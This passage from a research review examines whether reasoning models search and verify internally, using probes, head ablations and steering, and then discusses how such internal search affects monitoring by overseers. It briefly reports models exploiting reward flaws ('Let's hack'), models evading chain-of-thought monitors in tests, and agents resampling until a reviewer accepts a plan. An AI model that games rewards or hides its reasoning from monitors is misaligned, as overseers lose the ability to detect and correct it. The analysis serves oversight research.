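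d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in over a million reasoning traces, including traces from hundreds of training checkpoints. Such changes were rare, seldom improved accuracy and did not become more frequent with training. This is compatible with DeepSeek's rising counts of "wait", because a model can write the word more often without changing strategy more often. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro triggered a change artificially at moments of high uncertainty, accuracy reliably improved. Changing strategy can evidently help, but the models rarely did it at the right time.

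Other studies measure how much a written check changes the model's confidence. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer through 1,704 steps, taken from 314 responses, that its method had flagged as likely empty. The model's answer never changed during these steps, and 90% of them changed the final answer's probability by less than 0.001. The result supports the method's classification of those steps, but it doesn't show what share of all checks are empty.

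*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) alters a step in the text and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. In one example from Nemotron3-Nano, altering a verification step changed that confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion. That check fails the condition that checking must control the answer, at least as far as its wording is concerned.

### Replacing a single sentence

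In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of individual sentences before the answer is settled. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to reason by imitating R1. From 1,000 competition problems, they chose ten that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each.

A simple way to measure a sentence's effect is to interrupt the model before and after it and demand an answer each time. This underrates sentences that start a long calculation, because the calculation hasn't happened yet. Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish. For each sentence $S$, they sampled 100 continuations that included it and 100 in which the model wrote another sentence, $T$, in its place. They kept only replacements with a different meaning, written $T \not\approx S$, and computed

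$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big],$$

where $A'$ is the final answer without the sentence and $A$ is the final answer with it. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. If the model ends on one of two answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40% without the sentence and 10% and 90% with it, the divergence is about 0.75. If the sentence makes no difference, it is zero.

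Sentences that set out a plan, expressed uncertainty or backtracked had more effect than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20, and its expected accuracy fell over the next few sentences. In the thirteenth sentence, it set out to convert the number to decimal instead, and its expected accuracy rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model then compared 19 with its earlier 20, rechecked the conversion and found that the 20 had included a leading zero.

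This trace contains two competing answers and a comparison between them, and replacing one sentence changed the outcome. The replaced sentence stated a plan rather than evaluating an answer, so the experiment shows that written text can determine which line of reasoning the model follows, but not that a written evaluation does. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary and did not formally examine error correction.

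The results from Bogdan and colleagues are compatible with the low counts in *First Try Matters*, because the text could have a large effect on the answer before the model settles on one and very little afterwards. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems on which the outcome was uncertain, and ignored everything after the point where over 98% of continuations gave the same answer. *First Try Matters* included easy problems and counted only what follows the first answer.

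Another way to test whether a model checks its work is to plant an error in its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into chains of thought and found that models could recover and give the right final answer. They almost never recovered from errors they had made themselves. The highest rate was 1.9%, for an 8-billion-parameter R1 model on GSM8K, and every other rate was under 1%. A plausible reason is that planted errors clash with what the model would have written, which makes them easier to notice than errors the model itself found likely. Tests with planted errors may therefore overstate how well a model checks its own work.

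### Whether the search is systematic

A model can meet all three conditions and still search badly, for example by retrying the same candidates or missing a whole branch. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) calls a search systematic if it makes only legal moves, reaches a solution and visits no state unnecessarily.

They use a simple model to show why this matters. Suppose a tree has two branches at each of $d$ levels and $m$ solutions at the bottom, and $q$ is the chance that the model skips neither branch at a given point. With plenty of time, its chance of finding a solution is

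$$1-\left(1-q^{\,d-1}\right)^m.$$

With $q=0.9$ and ten solutions, success is nearly certain at five levels, 77% at 20 levels and 15% at 40. A benchmark of short problems would miss the weakness entirely. (The formula treats the solutions as if the model missed each one independently, although skipping a branch loses every solution on it.)

Lu and colleagues asked six reasoning models, from small distilled versions of R1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to find all the distinct orderings of a list with repeated elements, such as the three orderings of AAB. All six models found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and the share fell sooner for the smaller models.

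Their transcripts also show models returning to candidates they had already rejected in writing. While trying to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model computed 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 and then tried the same sum again more than once. Another alternated between the same two ideas 90 times until it ran out of tokens. In these cases, the written evaluation did not control the choice.

However, an unsystematic search is still a search. Monte Carlo tree search revisits promising states by design, so it would fail a rule against unnecessary visits. Listing thousands of orderings also tests whether a model can keep track of a very long output, and a model may fail at that for reasons unrelated to how it selects. The six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the problem sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about current models.

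### Turning off a verifier

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) intervened on the activations that produce a model's verdict on its own attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with R1-Zero's method until it wrote in a rigid format. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model tries one combination after another, marks each failure "(not 28)", and marks 40 × 14 ÷ 20 "(this works)".

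Because of this format, the researchers knew exactly where each verdict would appear. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to predict whether the model had found a solution. It was usually over 90% accurate from the first few layers onwards. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could also make the model wrongly declare success or failure, but the researchers give only examples and don't report how often this worked.

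The researchers looked for the source of the verdict in the model's *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model had just reached a correct result, 33 of its 576 heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. The researchers ranked these 33 heads by how strongly their weights activate later components linked to words such as "success".

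They then switched off the three highest-ranked heads in 300 games that the model had originally solved. In nearly all of them, the model reached the right combination, marked it as wrong and kept trying others. To test whether this came from general damage, they also switched off random sets of three and 33 heads, five of each size. Switching off only the later components made the model less confident of a correct result but usually didn't make it mark the result as wrong.

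This small model meets all three conditions in a simple form. Its text contains the candidates, its activations contain a verdict on the current candidate, and removing that verdict changes whether it stops or tries another. But the experiment doesn't show that the verdict influences which combination the model tries next, or that the model can rate an unfinished attempt, as the evaluator in tree of thoughts does. The task also makes checking unusually easy, because the prompt states the target number. The three heads read that number, so switching them off is a little like hiding it from the model.

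Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole circuit, and other small sets of heads also disable the check. When the base model was given five worked examples of the format, switching off all 33 heads disrupted the check almost every time, but switching off the same three was less effective. Reinforcement learning seems to have concentrated a mechanism that already existed. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, they had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads to disrupt the check. Even then, the model mostly mislabeled a correct result and then corrected itself, writing for example "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works", so whatever made the correction survived the ablation.

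### Reading the verdict and changing it

Most problems don't state the answer in the prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether activations still indicate that an intermediate answer is correct. They divided the reasoning of six open models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and trained a probe on the activations at the end of each part. For the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama, the probe's AUC (the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one) was 0.84 on MATH problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a related model without long reasoning, did much worse.

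The AUC may partly measure how hard each question is. The probe compares answers to different questions, so it could do fairly well by recognising easy ones. On MATH it was already 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a passage, long before the answer appeared. That could reflect either the question's difficulty or an early sign of how that attempt would end. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would separate these explanations.

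Zhang and colleagues then had code stop the model as soon as the probe's score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. The model normally continues even when its activations already indicate that the answer is right. The experiment meets the evaluation condition but doesn't test control, because the researchers never changed the signal. An outer loop did the selecting, using the probe as its evaluator.

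*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) explains why reading such a signal doesn't show that it controls the answer. Like many probes, Zhang and colleagues' probe reads the final layer, and by then the network has already done the computation that produced the signal. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) traces value signals to a small set of neurons and tests their role by intervening on them. These neurons serve much the same function as AlphaZero's value network.

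*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) changed how models evaluate their own answers. The researchers asked models how confident they were after each proposed answer and found a direction in the activations that separates high confidence from low. They then steered the model along this direction, starting at one of its proposed answers. Steering one way led the model to propose about four fewer answers and write about 1,300 fewer tokens. Steering the other way led to nearly five more answers and about 2,500 more tokens. There was little loss of accuracy in either case.

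An internal estimate of confidence therefore affects whether a model commits to an answer or keeps checking, but it is less clear that the estimate affects which answer the model chooses. Across three 32-billion-parameter models, about 87% of responses contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed around eight times on average. Most responses had no other answer to switch to, so steering probably changed mainly how often the model went back over the same one.

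### A direction that triggers "wait"

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They had GPT-4o label the backtracking sentences in 300 reasoning traces. They then computed a steering vector

$$v=\bar a_{\text{before backtracking}}-\bar a_{\text{all}},$$

where $\bar a$ is an average of activations. The first average comes from tokens roughly 8 to 13 places before the backtracking begins, so the vector reflects what precedes the word "wait", not the word itself.

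Ward and colleagues also computed the vector from the base model's activations on the same text. Adding this version to the reasoning model at the tenth layer still made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often. Neither this vector nor one computed from the reasoning model had that effect on the base model. The two vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction). Ward and colleagues conclude that training taught the model to respond to a representation that already existed in the base model. The reasoning model learned to reason by imitating R1's output, so the finding is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

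The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of the controls, though one of them, random noise, also made "wait" more common. The other controls were the average activation, an amplified copy of the model's own activations, and vectors computed from sentences that set up the problem or made deductions. The backtracking vector doesn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so it must act through later layers.

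The experiment has good controls but reveals little about selection, because it measured the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", not whether the model then tried a different approach or reached a better answer. It is also unclear whether the direction represents an evaluation. The direction was active across much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that jointly trigger backtracking.

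### Huginn-0125: reversals without writing

Huginn-0125 is a 3.5-billion-parameter *looped* model, which passes its activations repeatedly through the same four layers before it produces each token. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) counts $2+4r+2$ layers in a pass with $r$ loops, so 30 loops amount to 124 layers. A search inside a single forward pass could therefore use many more layers than the few dozen in an ordinary model of this size.

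In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) gave Huginn 260 questions with four possible answers each. After each of 30 loops, they ran the activations through the final layers and recorded the probability of each answer. Huginn's training had varied the number of loops, so the final layers had learned to decode activations from any stage.

One question was how to classify starfish, which aren't fish. The probabilities began roughly even, then favored "fish", and finally moved to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye count a reversal when one option leads for at least three loops, and another later leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases. The final answer was correct in 52% of the reversals, and in 72% the option that lost its lead was the wrong one closest in meaning to the question.

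They compare the 72% with a chance level of 25%. But the abandoned options in their breakdown are all wrong, and each question has three wrong options, so 33% is a fairer baseline. The result is still far above chance.

They also report 34% higher accuracy in cases with a reversal. If that difference is relative, accuracy in the other cases was only about 39%. The comparison can't show that reversing helped, because the two groups contain different questions. Reversals occur when a question misleads the model only at first, so questions that mislead it to the end fall in the group without reversals.

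Cui and Ye varied the difficulty by replacing the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones or by removing the correct option. The probabilities took 54% more loops to settle with plausible wrong options than with unrelated ones. They stayed spread out through all 30 loops when there was no correct option.

Shifting probabilities over given options may not amount to a search. The prompt supplies the candidates, so the model doesn't have to propose any, and nothing in the results suggests that it predicts new states. A reversal could also happen without any checking. Suppose "fish" gains 2 points immediately through word association and nothing afterwards, while "echinoderm" gains 0.2 points in every loop. "Fish" leads for nine loops, the two tie at the tenth, and "echinoderm" leads from the eleventh, although nothing ever rejected "fish". This process would also take longer to settle when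 the wrong options are more plausible.

Cui and Ye call the process a structured search, and their data are compatible with that. But they changed only the answer options, not the activations. The probability they recorded serves as both the score and the choice, so it doesn't identify a separate evaluation that someone could alter. A stronger test would be to find what lowers the probability of "fish", suppress it halfway through, and check whether the model still ends on "echinoderm".

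The probabilities Cui and Ye recorded show what the model would answer if stopped at that point, which may omit much of what the activations contain. Their method is still better suited to Huginn than the one in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which converted the model's states straight into words, without the final layers. With that method, the top word during the loops matched the one the model eventually wrote at only 15–25% of positions, compared with 63% at the end.

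### Where text and activations disagree

| Study | Alternatives | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Sometimes, as different answers in the text | Not isolated | Not tested |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Yes, in the text | Partly, in one detailed example | Sentences change the outcome, but verdicts not tested separately |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes, in the text | Yes, with errors | Absent when models retry rejected candidates |
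| Lee and colleagues | Yes, in the text | Yes, in the activations | Yes, over stopping or continuing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sometimes, as different answers in the text | Yes, in the activations | Not tested |
| *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions* | Rarely more than one answer | Yes, as confidence | Over the amount of rechecking |
| Ward and colleagues | Not identified | Not identified | Only over how often "wait" appears |
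| Cui and Ye | Yes, but supplied by the prompt | Not separate from the choice | Not tested |

The studies of written traces suggest that checking mostly has little effect, while the ablation by Lee and colleagues suggests that it is essential. Differences between the tasks explain much of this disagreement. In Countdown, most attempts are wrong, so the verdict after almost every line determines whether the model should continue. In the maths problems, Kang and colleagues started counting from an answer that was often already right.

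The findings on stopping are harder to reconcile. Raising a model's internal confidence makes it stop sooner, yet Zhang and colleagues found that models continue even when their activations already indicate a correct answer. Confidence may compete with a habit of rechecking learned in training. The two studies may also use different signals, since the first derived its confidence direction from the confidence that models state, while Zhang and colleagues based their probe on whether the models' answers were correct.

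Even when a written check has no effect, an evaluation inside the model may still determine the answer. If the activations already fix the verdict before the model writes "let me check", altering that sentence will change nothing. A researcher could test for this by writing "hopeless" into the text while steering the activations towards "promising", and seeing which one the answer follows. The planted-error experiment comes closest to this test. The models could still give the right answer after errors were inserted into the chain, so something other than the written steps must have determined it. When the models made the errors themselves, the final answer nearly always followed the text.

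## Conceptual arguments: what an inside loop changes for oversight

Researchers have had to replace sentences, steer activations or switch off attention heads to find out whether a model's evaluation of an option controls its choice. These experiments are unnecessary when a scaffold runs the search, because its code uses the score to make the choice. This is the main reason to expect a search to be easier to oversee when it runs outside the model.

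### The case for keeping the loop in code

A log of a tree of thoughts search can list every position the model proposed, how each was rated and which were deleted. Yao and colleagues claim that their method makes decisions easier to interpret because the intermediate positions are in readable language instead of low-level token values. They also note that a developer can vary the model, the proposer, the evaluator and the search algorithm independently. An overseer who distrusts the ratings can therefore send the same candidates to another evaluator and see whether the choice changes.

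*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) makes a broader case for *language agents*, programs that repeatedly call a language model and store the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as sentences. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town where code records what each agent observes and prompts a model to pick out the important memories and write a plan for the next day. Such an agent typically revises one plan instead of comparing many, but the same arguments apply to a search scaffold, which can also record the rejected candidates.

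Their argument starts from the difficulty of stating a goal as a mathematical reward. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the agent learned to flip the brick over. A language agent would get the instruction in English, and GPT-4 can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it. Training can also produce the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Agents trained to open chests with keys, in a place where keys were scarce, kept collecting them when there were more than enough. Developers can tell a language agent what the keys are for. Its plans are also readable, so a second model could grade each one for danger.

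They illustrate the possible benefit with an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who put the risk of catastrophe from losing control of artificial general intelligence, if someone builds it, at about 10%. He multiplied the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems then seek power (0.65), that this permanently disempowers humanity (0.4) and that the result is an existential catastrophe (0.95). Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower the first three numbers and get

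$$0.04\times0.325\times0.04\times0.95\approx0.0005,$$

or 0.05%. Milder reductions give 1.9%. The size of each reduction is an assumption, so the results are only as good as the argument for language agents.

### What the log leaves out

Although the prompt states the goal, the network produces the score. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar design, in which programmers write the search algorithm and train a model to predict the reward. This design avoids some ways of learning the wrong objective, but many scoring functions can fit the training data equally well and still disagree in new situations. Position and length bias in LLM judges are mild versions of this problem.

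Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model's inner processes remain uninterpretable, but reply that human neurons are uninterpretable too and we still understand people through their reasons. They expect a model's list of pros and cons for a plan to match how it would change the plan in other circumstances. The interventions on written reasoning give this empirical claim only mixed support.

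Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider experiments in which models justified an answer that the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. They reply that a language agent's prompts would contain no such hints, and that GPT-4 did not show the effect when they tried it. But an agent that reads websites or emails takes in text from strangers, so its developers can't guarantee that its prompts are free of hints. A reader raised a related objection in a comment on the Alignment Forum version of their essay. Paul Christiano had worried about attacks on the base model in a similar design, and his solutions had significant drawbacks, but the reader saw no comparable discussion for language agents.

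A log also can't show options the proposer never suggested. Suppose a delivery company asks an agent to cut fuel costs, and all five of its proposals reduce vehicle maintenance. The evaluator may correctly choose the least harmful of the five, but nothing in the log indicates that combining routes was left out. A reasoning model may also have considered and dropped other options in its chain of thought before returning the five.

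In the tree-of-thoughts crosswords, GPT-4 rejected the obsolete word "agend", which shows that scores can look sound and still lead to a wrong choice. An overseer reading the log would see a board containing "agend", the verdict "impossible", and a return to an earlier board, as the algorithm prescribes. Most human readers would agree that the word looks like a typo. Asking GPT-4 again would probably produce the same verdict, but a dictionary could correct it, and Yao and colleagues suggest looking such things up outside the model.

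Shared errors also weaken a safeguard that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose, in which the agent acts only if ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. Let $e$ be the chance that one copy recommends a harmful plan through an independent slip, and $c$ the share of situations in which a common flaw leads every copy to recommend it. All ten then agree on the harmful plan with probability

$$c+(1-c)e^{10}.$$

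With $e=0.1$ and no common flaw, this is one in ten billion. If a common flaw affects 1% of situations, this rises to 1%, and adding copies won't reduce it.

Using a different model as the checker should help, and they suggest that GPT-4 could grade the plans of a more advanced model. If a plan fails, the program would stop the agent and someone would investigate the model. Stopping matters because a program that keeps asking for new plans until one passes is searching for any plan the grader accepts, including plans it accepts by mistake. The AI co-mathematician sometimes did this with its reviewers.

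Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it would be very difficult for the model inside the scaffold to pursue a goal of its own, partly because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent. That assumption is less plausible now that developers train models specifically to act as agents. Their other reason is stronger. The model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so a long-term plan would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The main argument for monitoring a chain of thought is very similar.

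### When the search is in the written reasoning

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, recommends using automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of harmful intent. *Monitorability* is how well such monitoring can work.

They give two reasons it might. The first is necessity, which follows from the fixed depth of a forward pass. If a problem takes 1,000 sequential steps and a network can perform at most 100 per pass, it needs at least ten passes in sequence, so intermediate results must go through the text at least nine times. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. In tests, models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward.

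When a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, some information must pass through the text, but people may not understand it, and it may leave out the part they need. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to write understandable reasoning by default because they learned from human language. A model could still write only harmless-looking steps and do the rest in its activations. Ideally, the text of a search would include the rejected candidates and the real reasons for rejecting them, but a single explicit statement of harmful intent is enough for a monitor to raise an alarm.

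Reinforcement learning has mixed effects on oversight. Korbak and colleagues observe that training treats the chain of thought "largely the same as activations", rewarding it only indirectly, through the final answer. Training therefore puts less pressure on the reasoning to look good than on the answer, but it also puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to stay readable. Rewarding the reasoning itself could make it safer or easier to follow, but could also make it a less accurate account of how the model decides. Even a penalty on length could lead the model to leave out important steps.

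*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two aspects of monitorability. *Legibility* is roughly whether a reader can follow the text, and *coverage* (unrelated to pass@k) is roughly whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Another language model scores both, so the method is easy to run but depends on an LLM judge. A clear and complete argument could score well even if the model that wrote it had already reached its answer. Detecting that requires testing whether changing the text changes the answer.

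### When part of the loop leaves no text

Looped models such as Huginn-0125 weaken the argument from necessity. If repeating some layers lets each pass perform 250 steps instead of 100, the 1,000-step problem needs three transfers through the text instead of nine. The model may still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes the concern that sparser reasoning is harder to understand.

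This became a public dispute in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used such a design in part of GPT-6 Astra. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*). Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading chains of thought had been one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

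OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If the flags relied partly on the models' written reasoning, lower monitorability could explain some of the drop. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

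Looping is probably not the only cause of harder monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text reasoned better without a chain of thought, as did models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase models' control over the chain. The first trend weakens the necessity of writing reasoning down, and the second makes the propensity to do so less reliable. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that monitoring was again less effective in some tests of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

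None of this shows that Astra runs a search in its activations. A model can leave reasoning out of its text without comparing any candidates internally. But if it did run such a search, an overseer would have much less to work with:

| | Loop in code | Loop in the chain of thought | Loop in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the candidates | Read the log | Read the text, if the model wrote them down | Decode them from activations |
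| Finding the evaluation | Read the scores | Read the verdicts, which may not be the real reasons | Train a probe |
| Testing what controls the choice | Read the code | Edit a verdict and resample | Steer or ablate |
| Replacing the evaluator | Call another model or program | Retrain the model | Retrain the model |

### Whether written search makes a model a learned optimizer

The 2019 definition of "optimizer" requires both an internal search and an internal objective. But Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the term has no general and precise definition, so part of the disagreement is about what it means.

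The best case for applying the term to a model that searches in its written reasoning treats the chain of thought as working memory and only the final answer as output. Training shapes the chain of thought in much the same way as it shapes activations. Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to make learned search more likely, and gave the example of networks that pass activations from one time step to the next. Text plays a similar role. Code appends each token but never compares candidates, so any selection rule has to be in the learned weights. The search also doesn't have to be a separate planner hidden inside the network, because Hubinger and colleagues apply the term to the network as a whole.

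The small Countdown model that Lee and colleagues studied fits this description fairly well, since it stops or tries another combination depending on its internal verdict. Its search is crude, but if correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, stopping at the first correct answer finds an output with the highest score.

The best argument against this view starts from the requirement that internal structure, not behavior, decides the matter. A chain of thought that looks like a search could be a learned habit of writing attempts and corrections, in which each sentence prompts the next and nothing is compared. Most of the evidence about general reasoning models comes from their transcripts, and many of the checks in them change nothing. It is also doubtful that the model has an objective of its own. In Countdown, the user supplies the target, and the model will pursue 28 in one game and 24 in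 the next, unlike an agent that keeps looking for red objects whatever its designers wanted.

However, a goal in the prompt doesn't determine which criterion the model uses to judge its candidates. Hubinger and colleagues describe an environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will behave identically there. Similarly, a model trained on programming problems might choose between drafts by whether they do what the user asked or by whether they would pass the automatic tests. Either criterion would give the same results as long as the tests caught every mistake.

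The Countdown model therefore qualifies on a loose reading of the definition, although its objective is little more than a comparison with a number in the prompt. The case that general reasoning models qualify is weaker, because the experiments have not identified a criterion that such a model applies to its candidates across many tasks. Researchers could look for one by giving the model programming problems whose tests accept a program that doesn't do what the user asked, and seeing which draft it keeps.
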